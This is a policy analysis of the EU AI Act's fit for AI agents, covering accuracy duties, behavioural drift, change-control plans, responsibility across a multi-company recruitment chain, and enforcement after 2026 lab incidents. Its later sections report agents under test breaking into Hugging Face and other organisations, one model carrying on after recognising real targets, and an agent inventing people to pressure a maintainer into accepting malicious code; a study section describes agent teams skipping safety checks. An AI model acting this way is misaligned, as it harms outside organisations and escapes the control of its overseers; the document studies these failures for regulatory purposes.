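To tell whether an agent has changed, a regulator needs a record of how well it worked when the provider assessed it. Article 15 is supposed to supply one. It requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. In the instructions for use, providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metric used to measure it.

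Accuracy is easy to measure for a program that reads dates from CVs, because each date is right or wrong. It is harder to measure for an agent that chooses whom to interview. Suppose two experienced recruiters each pick five people from the same 300 applicants and agree on three. An agent that agrees with each of them on three does as well as they do, but an accuracy figure of 60 percent would make it look poor. The firm could instead count how many of the agent's choices succeeded in the job, but nobody knows how the 295 rejected applicants would have done.

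Errors also accumulate over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes a 10-step task without error 90 percent of the time and a 50-step task only 61 percent of the time. Agents do correct some of their mistakes, so the real figures may be higher, but a buyer still can't infer much about accuracy per task from accuracy per step. Consistency is also hard to define. An agent that books interviews for Thursday on one run and Wednesday on the next is inconsistent, though both days may suit everyone.

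Gardhouse and Oueslati find robustness, a related requirement in Article 15, more promising, but say the Act deals with it narrowly, through measures such as technical redundancy (backup systems, for example). A backup system prevents neither gradual shifts in an agent's objectives nor breakdowns that occur only after long use. They want the technical standards to explain how accuracy, consistency and robustness apply to open-ended tasks. According to the European Parliament's research service, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

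The standards writers have few tested methods to draw on. Nannini and colleagues report that researchers often use one language model to grade another, despite known biases, and that studies of several agents working together are hard to reproduce.

A provider could still report useful figures, such as how often the agent misreads a date or writes to the wrong person, how much the shortlist changes when the agent reads the same 300 CVs twice, and whether selection rates differ between groups. These figures don't show that the agent chose the best five people, but the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and a regulator could reasonably accept them as evidence of that. Article 15 is awkward for agents, but probably not impossible to satisfy.

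### Drift that nobody can trace

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently comply with the Act, because the provider has to prove compliance. A provider that cannot detect when its agent leaves the limits of the original assessment cannot show that the agent meets the requirements on logging, oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after sale.

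The reasoning is sound, and Article 12 supports it by requiring high-risk systems to log events that help to identify a substantial modification. A provider with no record of what its agent's memory contained in March cannot tell whether the agent's behaviour in June reflects a real change or ordinary variation between runs.

The word "currently" is too strong, because Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, before the EU postponed the high-risk duties. An agent already on sale would come under the rules only if its design changed significantly, and drift through accumulated notes may not count as such a change. If it doesn't, the agent could keep drifting without ever having to comply.

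"Untraceable" also carries much of the argument. The conclusion does not cover agents whose changes the provider can reconstruct, and providers can make changes easier to reconstruct. The software firm could wipe the agent's memory after each vacancy, for instance, or fix the list of tools it may use. Nannini and colleagues propose a minimum of their own:

- dated copies of the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals;
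- continuous comparison of its behaviour with the original assessment;
- an automatic alarm when the difference passes a limit;
- a written procedure for deciding whether the change is a substantial modification.

Rath's study of groups of agents found that drift is measurable but does not progress at a steady rate, so an occasional check could miss a sudden change.

The firm has to compare the agent's current results with those of the version originally assessed. Suppose the share of shortlisted applicants with career gaps falls by one percentage point a month, from 20 percent to 8 percent over a year. An alarm that sounds when the share differs by more than three points from the previous month's will never sound. If it uses the assessed version's share as the baseline instead, it will sound in the fourth month. To get enough data, the firm could run a fixed set of several hundred test CVs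 through each customer's copy of the agent every month.

Schnurr proposes a similar approach for updates. Routine changes would stay outside the regime, and the provider would periodically check whether many small ones add up to a substantial modification. Schnurr warns that this would add to the compliance burden. CERRE's members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gave support or comments for the series in which the paper appears, and would benefit from a light rule for routine updates. The periodic check is still a sensible safeguard, because without it a provider could replace most of an agent in small steps and never reassess it.

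An agent whose behaviour changes over time in ways that can't be traced may still reach the market. Providers of recruitment systems carry out their own assessments, so a firm can describe a monitoring system in its file and never look at the results. A national authority would discover this only by asking for the records.

### Changes planned in advance

The Act already allows for agents that change, because Article 43 exempts learning that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation. A software firm could specify in that documentation what its agent may remember about past hires and how far those notes may change the ranking. No new assessment would be due as long as the agent stayed within those limits.

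How strict the exemption for planned changes is depends on how narrowly the provider describes them in the file. Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the scope of the first assessment. A sentence such as "the agent adapts to the employer's preferences" would cover almost any change, even if the provider had tested none. Recital 128 requires the provider to have assessed the planned changes as well as listed them, so such a sentence should not be enough. However, no outside body reads the file for a recruitment system before it is sold.

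American medical device regulation has a more developed version, in which an outside body reviews the plan. In December 2022, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. Any other significant change needs a new application.

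The FDA's December 2024 guidance on devices that use AI divides the plan into three parts. The right-hand column below shows how the software firm might write such a plan for the recruitment agent, with invented figures.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Replace the underlying model up to twice a year; add no new tools |
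| Modification protocol | Data, tests, pass marks and the procedure for release | Rerun 1,000 old applications; release only if the agent reads 99% of dates correctly and no group's selection rate moves more than 3 points from the assessed version |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | The new model may write clearer letters but penalise career gaps; the group comparison should catch this |

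In February 2020, before the 2022 law, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. In its 2021 action plan for AI in medical software, the agency highlighted the manufacturer's use of a predetermined change control plan for future modifications.

The approach would work well for replacing the recruitment agent's underlying model, which happens on a known date and can wait for tests. It suits the agent's memory less well because the notes change every day, so the firm would have to limit what the agent may write down or test the notes regularly. Medical software also has clearer pass marks, because specialists can judge whether an ultrasound image is good enough for a diagnosis. For shortlists, the firm would have to use the partial measures described under Article 15.

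A pre-declared plan that works for one system can also cause problems in another. Schnurr describes a hospital where system A predicts each patient's risk before surgery and system C monitors patients for deterioration afterwards, with tighter alarm limits for those A rated high-risk. A's provider recalibrates it on newer data under a pre-declared plan, and its scores become more accurate for elderly patients. But C's provider tested C on the old scores, which meant something slightly different. If A now rates fewer elderly patients as high-risk, C will monitor more of them with looser limits. C may perform worse although nobody has changed it, and A's update probably isn't a substantial modification.

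### The one-third rule for modified models

Under the Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Companies usually modify models by fine-tuning them (training them further on their own data). The law firm Orrick, which compares the draft and final texts in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), expects the guidelines to change further as the technology develops.

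For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. If the software firm fine-tunes that model on old hiring decisions using 10^21 operations, it uses 0.01 percent of the original compute, and the laboratory remains the model's provider. A company can work out in advance whether it will cross this threshold, which is an advantage over Article 3(23).

But compute is a poor measure of how much an agent has changed. Fine-tuning on a few thousand biased hiring decisions could change whom the agent rejects while using far less compute than the one-third threshold. Adding memories, tools or permissions uses no training compute. The rule also applies only to models, so the recruitment agent, as a system, is still subject to the substantial modification test however little compute the firm used.

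## Provider and deployer roles when several companies' agents act together

The test for substantial modification applies when somebody changes a system. An applicant can also be harmed when three companies' unchanged agents work badly together. The EU AI Act's provider and deployer roles work for a single agent, but neither covers what several companies' agents do together.

### How the applicant was rejected

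Suppose it is 2028 and the high-risk duties apply to all three agents in the recruitment example. An HR officer tells the employer's agent to find five warehouse managers who are "reliable and ready to start". The agent asks a recruitment agency's agent for reliable candidates with recent experience. The agency's agent turns this into a job board search for people in continuous employment. The job board's ranking agent counts any gap of more than six months as a break in employment and removes 400 of the 2,000 matching profiles.

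One of the 400 is an experienced manager who spent a year on sick leave. The ranking agent forwards the best 100 of the remaining profiles. The agency's agent writes to all 100 and keeps the 20 who reply fastest, and the employer's agent picks five. Nobody at any company decided to exclude people who have been ill, but two agents turned the HR officer's request for someone reliable into a filter on sick leave.

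Seven companies had a part in this. The employer and the agency each bought an agent from a different software firm, and both firms use the same AI laboratory's model. The job board built its own agent on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

| Company | Role under the Act | What it knows | What it controls | What it logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Deployer of its agent | The vacancy and 20 candidates | Its agent's instructions and permissions | Its request and the list it received |
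| Employer's software firm | Provider of that agent | How the agent performed in tests | Design and updates | Faults that customers report |
| Agency | Deployer of its agent | The employer's request and 100 candidates | Which job boards the agent may search | Search terms, messages, reply times |
| Agency's software firm | Provider of that agent | How the agent usually words a search | Design and updates | Faults that customers report |
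| Job board | Provider and deployer of the ranking agent | All 2,000 profiles and the six-month cut-off | The filter and the ranking | The removal of the 400 |
| AI laboratory | Provider of the model in the two bought agents | The model's general abilities | The model and its updates | Requests it has no reason to connect |
| Open-weight developer | Provider of the model in the ranking agent | The model's general abilities | Nothing after the download | Nothing |

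Only the job board has a record of the rejection. It has no information about what the vacancy required, and the applicant's profile shows a gap but not the reason for it.

### What each company owes

The job board has the most duties. Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use", so a company that builds a ranking agent and runs it itself is both provider and deployer. Article 72 also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and, "where relevant", to analyse their interaction with other AI systems. This is the closest the Act comes to a duty covering the whole chain. But the job board can analyse only what reaches it. Here it received a search for people in continuous employment, and its agent roughly followed that search.

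Osmond and Jego argue that the split between provider and deployer breaks down when a deployer takes an open-weight model, adds software that lets it act in a loop, and connects it to a live database. They conclude that the Act has no clear way to attribute the combined system's actions. The job board has done this, but attribution under the Act seems clear enough in its case because one company holds both roles. Attribution becomes difficult when the job board's agent starts dealing with other companies' agents.

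The agency starts as a deployer but can become a provider. Under Article 25, a company becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Connecting the agent to the job board could count as a substantial modification by the agency, and adding the video-scoring service could count as one by the employer.

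The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote Article 25(2) to set out in more detail the help such a company gets. The original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but must cooperate closely with the new provider. It must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The agency could therefore ask its software firm how the agent turns "reliable" into search terms. The agency has no such right against the job board, because it did not modify the job board's system.

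An exception also weakens the duty to cooperate, which does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Suppose the agency had used a general office assistant whose maker consistently excluded hiring. The agency would become the provider of a high-risk system, but the maker would owe it nothing under Article 25(2), leaving the agency without the documents it needs to comply with the high-risk rules. This is fair to a maker that never wanted the business, but it gives the applicant less protection.

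The employer's duties give this applicant little protection. Under Article 26(4), a deployer must ensure that input data are relevant and representative, but only "to the extent the deployer exercises control" over them. The employer chose the agency but not the filter. Its duty to tell applicants about the system does not help either, because its own agent never processed this applicant's profile.

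The two model makers have duties for their models but not for the recruitment agents as such. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the code of practice for systemic-risk models covers coordination failures with other AI systems as a source of risk. A model maker can test for such failures in general, but it cannot foresee that one customer's agent will turn "reliable" into "continuously employed".

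### Whether sending a request makes a company a deployer

The Act does not specify whether a company whose agent sends a request to another company's agent is "using" the second agent "under its authority". If it is, the agency is a deployer of the ranking agent as well as its own, and must oversee the ranking agent too. If it isn't, the job board is the ranking agent's only deployer.

There is a good argument for treating the agency as a deployer. A recruiter who types search terms into an online screening service is using that service, and this should not change because an agent typed the terms. But the agency cannot see the six-month cut-off, change it or stop the ranking agent, so it has little authority in the ordinary sense.

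I think whether an agency is a deployer of the ranking agent should depend on how it came to deal with the job board. An agency that pays for a subscription and chooses the search settings looks like a deployer, but one whose agent found the job board by itself that morning does not. The employer, which may not know that the job board took part, is probably not a deployer under any interpretation.

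Neither reading works well. If every company that sends a request becomes a deployer, several companies must oversee an agent that only one of them can alter. If none of them does, nobody outside the job board has any duty concerning the filter. In December 2025 the Commission announced that it would develop guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain in 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). Those guidelines would be a good place to settle which companies count as deployers.

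Uncertainty about roles already takes up companies' time. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, Sharma describes assessing about a dozen organisations that use AI. Teams spent weeks debating whether they were providers or deployers, then stopped without recording how they used each system or whom to call when one went wrong. The sample is small and Sharma runs a consultancy in this field, but a company that has no list of its own AI systems is unlikely to know which outside agents those systems contact.

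### The many-hands problem

Responsibility, control and knowledge are split among so many parties that none has a complete view of the risk. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem", a term Helen Nissenbaum used for computing in 1996. The Act accounts for this split by assigning duties to each role, on the assumption that companies further down the chain can manage risks using what those further up tell them. But an employer may be told too little or too late, and may have no technical way to override an agent.

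They identify two cases in which this becomes worse. The first is when agents interact, because managing the risks requires information about the whole network, which no single company can collect. The second is when an agent depends on a calendar connection, search tool or similar product whose supplier may be neither a model provider nor a system provider. The Act then relies mainly on a contract between that supplier and the provider of the high-risk system. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that companies already collect under the Act.

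The recruitment example supports most of this, but sometimes a single company has the missing knowledge. The job board could explain the rejection from one entry in its log if somebody asked. Pooled reports would include that entry only if someone had first recognised it as a problem.

Thirty experts who met in Valencia in March 2026 reached a similar view. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) argues that accountability for agents does not have to be created from scratch, but that existing duties, which the law divides by role and sector, must be made to work across a whole chain. It also argues that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating and correcting problems. The employer has the authority to reject the agency's list but lacks the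 information that would give it a reason to.

### Reporting the rejection as a serious incident

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national authority, including those in which the system "directly or indirectly" leads to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Long-term illness can count as a disability, and a filter that mainly excludes disabled people can be indirect discrimination unless the company justifies it. The rejection could therefore qualify as a serious incident. The European Commission (2025) notes in its draft guidance on Article 73 that the Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident", which leaves some doubt about whether an event counts when every agent worked as designed.

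Suppose the applicant hears about the vacancy from a former colleague and complains to the employer. The employer's log contains only a request and 20 names, and the applicant's is not among them. If the employer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform its provider, then the authorities. Its provider is its own software firm, whose agent never received the applicant's details. Article 26 does not require the employer to contact the agency or the job board.

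A provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days after a death. If the employer cannot reach its software firm, it takes on the reporting duties itself. According to the law firm Freshfields, this also applies when the provider does not answer within 24 hours. The employer could then have to explain what happened even though it has almost no evidence.

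Even with all the logs, the cause an investigator identifies depends on which harm they are examining. The filter plainly caused the job board to drop the applicant, but it is less clear whether it prevented an interview. Suppose that without the filter the applicant had a 30 percent chance of reaching the top 100, then a 20 percent chance of being among the fastest to reply, then a 25 percent chance of being picked from the last 20. The chance of an interview would have been 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 1.5 percent. The filter denied the applicant fair consideration, but very probably they would not have been interviewed anyway.

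A case with no filter would be harder still. Suppose each of the three agents selects people with career gaps at 80 percent of the rate for everyone else, and each provider has decided that 80 percent is acceptable. People with career gaps would then get through the whole chain at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, of the rate for everyone else, although each company's monitoring would show its agent within its limit.

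The Act requires only a reasonable likelihood, not certainty, and the provider may file an incomplete report first and finish it later. An authority that received one could then ask each company for its records. The problem arises before any report is filed, because the company that hears the complaint has no sign that its system was involved, and the complaint never reaches the company with the evidence.

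Evidence can also disappear in the meantime. A provider investigating an incident may not alter its system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the cause until it has informed the authorities. That duty covers "the AI system concerned", so if the employer's software firm files the report, the job board can still change its own cut-off the next day from six months to twelve, without knowing that anyone is investigating.

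### Agents run by private people

A private person who runs an agent is usually not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. Article 2(10) separately exempts individuals from deployer duties when their activity is purely personal. If the applicant had used a personal agent to search for jobs and answer the agency's messages, and it had replied a day late, nobody on the applicant's side would have had a deployer's duties. The company that sold the personal agent would still be its provider.

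The exception makes sense for someone who asks an agent to plan a holiday, but less so when the agent's actions affect strangers. In February 2026 an agent reportedly publicly attacked a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, and at first nobody could say who was running it. Maintainers of free software projects have no contract with the people who send in code, and often know them only by an account name.

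Running such an agent may or may not count as a personal activity. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice refused to apply a similar exception in data protection law to a woman who published details about her colleagues on a public website. A court could take the same view of an agent that publishes posts about a stranger. But such a ruling would have little effect under the AI Act, because Article 26 applies only to deployers of high-risk systems, and an agent that contributes code and writes blog posts is not normally high-risk.

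A hobbyist who builds an agent may also be its provider, since the exemption for personal use mentions only deployers. If the system isn't high-risk, the main duty would be to make sure people are told they are dealing with AI, and the notice would not have to name the person behind it. Rules that attribute an agent's acts to its user can't be applied until somebody finds the user.

### Responsibility in teams of agents

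Agents can lose track of responsibility even when one company runs all of them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where safety conflicted with cost or commercial goals. In the software experiments, the team had one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. The manager split the work into eight parts, one for each programmer. Each set-up ran about 30 times on each of five models.

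In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000, so no program could do both, and the agents had to choose. When both used Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models.

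The researchers then used another model to read the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Across the models, a single agent beat the team by 24 points, and by 4 points once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. An agent working alone treated the whole program as its job, while each agent in a team kept to its own part.

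Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did telling them to report concerns to the manager. Having the manager name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The share of cases caught was 26 points higher than with the ordinary team, although results varied between models. Combining the lead with a written safety specification raised the share by 32 points and was the most reliable remedy.

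The results were weaker on other tasks. When the agents built a news recommender, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models, and the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. On consulting proposals written with an older model, Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's score above the single agent's.

These numbers do not transfer directly to the three recruitment companies. The agents in the study shared a goal and a workspace, and all the models came from Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. Companies also have reasons to be careful that agents in a test lack, such as fines and lost customers. But separate companies are probably worse placed to repair faults, because the safety lead could open and repair every part of the program, whereas nobody at the employer can open the job board's ranking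 agent. The result for personal responsibility is also a problem for the Act, which gives every company duties for its own system but puts nobody in charge of the combination.

### Contracts, identifiers and shared logs

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies an AI system, model, tool or service used in it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. In the recruitment example, a useful contract would require the job board to disclose any filter that removes candidates and to warn customers before changing it.

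Agents can find new partners faster than companies can negotiate contracts. If 50 agencies deal with 20 job boards, covering every pair takes 1,000 agreements, so in practice each job board would offer its standard terms. The stronger party can then pass its risks to the weaker one. Article 25(4) also binds the provider, here the agency's software firm, which may never have heard of the job board its customer's agent chose. The applicant is not a party to any of these contracts and usually could not enforce them. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that voluntary terms will produce the cooperation that agents need.

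An identifier would help when a company or volunteer maintainer does not know whose agent it is dealing with. An issuing body would check who runs an agent and give the agent a digital credential. The agent would present the credential with each request, and the recipient would verify it and record the name of the responsible organisation. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which promotes open standards for agents, describes a shared identity method of this kind, but the Act doesn't require one. AAIF notes that the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI does not cover an agent that talks only to another machine. The EU's database of high-risk systems won't identify every deployer either, because public bodies are the only deployers that must register. If a thousand private employers used the same recruitment agent, the database would contain only its provider's entry.

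Identifiers reduce privacy somewhat, since a person who now runs an agent anonymously for harmless reasons would have to register with someone. They also work only if websites turn away agents without one, and a dishonest operator can pretend that the agent is a person or steal a credential. An identifier would have been far more useful to the matplotlib maintainer than to the recruitment companies, for whom it solves very little because the employer already knows the agency and the agency knows the job board.

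Shared logs deal more directly with the rejection. The employer's agent could attach a case number to its request, and each later agent could pass the number on. AAIF recommends recording what an agent requested, what happened, and which model and policy version were active. An investigator with the case number would find "reliable" in the employer's log, "continuous employment" in the agency's and "no gap over six months" in the job board's, and could see where the meaning changed. Deployers may delete their logs after six months, so an applicant who finds out after that may be too late.

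Detailed logs can also harm the people they are meant to protect. A full record of this search would hold 2,000 people's employment histories, and a gap in one of them may reveal an illness. Jenkins and colleagues describe this as a paradox, because recording enough to hold companies accountable can become surveillance. They suggest showing each party only the entries it is entitled to see, sealing records cryptographically so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, and keeping evidence of incidents longer than routine data. The job board would also be reluctant to reveal how it ranks people, because its competitors would like to know.

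These measures leave open who should act on what is found in the logs. One option is to hold the company that starts the chain responsible for the result, much as Srinivasan and colleagues gave one agent the whole program to look after. The applicant would then complain to the employer, and the employer would have to get an answer from the agency and the job board. That is a heavy duty for a small warehouse company, and it would be fair only if the employer could also insist on seeing the filter and having it removed. Joint liability, which the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to defective products, would instead let a claimant claim against any of the companies responsible.

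## The 2026 incidents in which agents under test reached outside organisations

The three companies in the recruitment chain had used their agents on real vacancies, so each agent at least had a provider and a deployer under the AI Act. In the spring and summer of 2026, agents still under test got into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each published an account of its own case.

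### Three tests that reached real organisations

In July, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. The company ran the models without the safeguards in its public products to see the most they could do. Over about two and a half days, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. They took control of some of its servers and gained access to a limited amount of private data.

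According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never meant to release carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part and copied some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) had disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and a week later it added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

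Agents under test also affected organisations other than Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the state's attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The state's list of affected organisations includes the free software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and a German site called DseWiki. Agents also took data from Australian government websites.

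OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had reached the real systems of three organisations. In each run, the model was supposed to find hidden information in a fictional company's network. Irregular, an outside testing firm, ran the environment, and a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left the environment connected to the internet. In the most serious case, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. A run of Mythos 5 affected 15 real systems, including one at a security company that it had not targeted. An internal research model got into the third organisation's systems.

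The three models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 identified the systems as real in its written reasoning and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but returned to the view that it was in a simulation. The internal model, the newest of the three, stopped. Anthropic finds this mildly encouraging but warns that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison.

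AISI's case came from a hacking exercise it ran 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Unlike the two companies, AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose.

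These accounts all come from the organisations that ran the tests, though METR, an independent evaluator, has investigated OpenAI's case with the research group Redwood Research. How OpenAI learned of the attack is disputed. OpenAI writes that its own security alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents, and that the staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. The California Attorney General alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed first in both versions, since it had announced a break-in on 16 July.

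### Deployer, market and overseer

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agents | OpenAI | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | AISI |
| Models | An internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model | Mostly Mythos 5, some GPT-5.6 Sol |
| On the market in the tested form? | No | No | No |
| Time from first known intrusion to discovery by the tester | About nine days | About three months | Up to three days |

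In the OpenAI and AISI cases, the deployer is easy to identify because each organisation ran agents under its own authority and for its own purposes. The Anthropic case is less clear because Anthropic set the task while Irregular ran the environment, but both had agreed to the test and each knew who the other was.

Naming the deployer achieves little, however, because a deployer's main duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a hacking exercise is not on the Act's list of sensitive uses. AISI is also outside the EU, and the Act covers a deployer there only if someone uses its system's output inside the EU. The assumption that one identifiable organisation is behind each agent mostly held in these cases, but the Act's rules for deployers still required nothing of that organisation.

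Nobody had to appoint an overseer either, because Article 14 also covers only high-risk systems. People designed the tests and read the results, but they did not follow the agents closely enough to stop them. AISI's alert came from general security monitoring, and the institute concedes that monitoring built for the test could have flagged the behaviour sooner. Its staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. One OpenAI team noticed agents gaining forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what it meant.

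Anthropic could not practically have read all 141,006 runs. At 30 seconds a run, one person would need 1,175 hours, and a long hacking transcript takes far more than 30 seconds to read. A reviewer who read a random 1 percent of the runs, about 1,400, would have had a 6 percent chance of opening any of the six relevant runs. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it found all three incidents within a day of starting its review.

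### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development of a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that exist solely for scientific research. The drafters wanted to let laboratories experiment without first meeting rules written for products.

Testers relying on the exemption must still obey other EU law, such as data protection law. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which Article 3 defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation.

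Lawyers argue that the exemption puts the summer's tests outside the Act, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). But people familiar with the Commission's work told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

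The lawyers have the stronger argument about OpenAI's internal model. OpenAI never offered it to anyone, so everything the model did came before it was placed on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release.

GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to exempt because it was already on the market when its agents joined the attack. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, and removing a safeguard for a test is a much smaller step than most such work. That would weaken any argument by OpenAI that the version under test, with its safeguards reduced, was not the one it sold. The same reasoning might apply to the internal model if it came from the same original training run as Sol. OpenAI describes the two as comparable in scale, which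 doesn't show whether they share a training run.

Article 55 also requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use. A company with such a model on the market therefore has a duty to manage the risks of its laboratory work too. I think this is the Commission's best route, because it would only have to show that OpenAI or Anthropic had assessed the dangers of its own testing badly, not that the break-in itself was unlawful under the Act.

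The exception for real-world testing probably does not apply to these incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both meant their agents to stay in a simulation, and an accident is hard to describe as a test of a system for its intended purpose. AISI's tests with open internet access fit the wording better, but AISI was measuring other organisations' models, not preparing a product for sale.

On this reading, the Act covers only part of a single attack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports from a court filing that about 700 agents took part. Whether the Act covered an agent's actions would depend on which model the agent was running on, though the model made no difference to Hugging Face.

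The Commission gained its power to fine model providers only on 2 August 2026, after the intrusions, so a company fined for its conduct in July alone could also object that no such penalty existed at the time. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the company's risk assessment was still inadequate after 2 August.

### The AI Office's requests for information

The AI Office began enforcement with a small team. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

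OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, dpa-AFX reported on 9 October in the German wire story *KI-Angriffe* (2026). On the same day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the Act's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. In Dublin five days later, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. She did not name the companies, but Euronews named them in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and asked whether the Act covers models that escape a test.

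According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about EU effects matters because Article 55 concerns systemic risks at EU level. The German site on California's list may be one place where the EU was affected.

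Bloomberg reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission publicly confirmed only that it had "sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Act allows fines for incomplete or misleading answers to these requests, as well as for breaches of the main duties.

Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell ask EU leaders to go further. They want the Commission to use every step available to it, from evaluating models to fines and removal from the market. They also note that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check those declarations. The incidents are a good example of the problem with relying on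 providers. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations only because it went looking, and the two organisations it had contacted by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins.

### California's duties for internal use

California's SB 53, which covers developers above a compute threshold, applies even before a model reaches the market. It defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services periodic summaries of how they have assessed catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The office provides a confidential channel for these summaries on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The form for reporting a critical safety incident must also include a question about whether internal use was involved, according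 to the statute on CounselStack.

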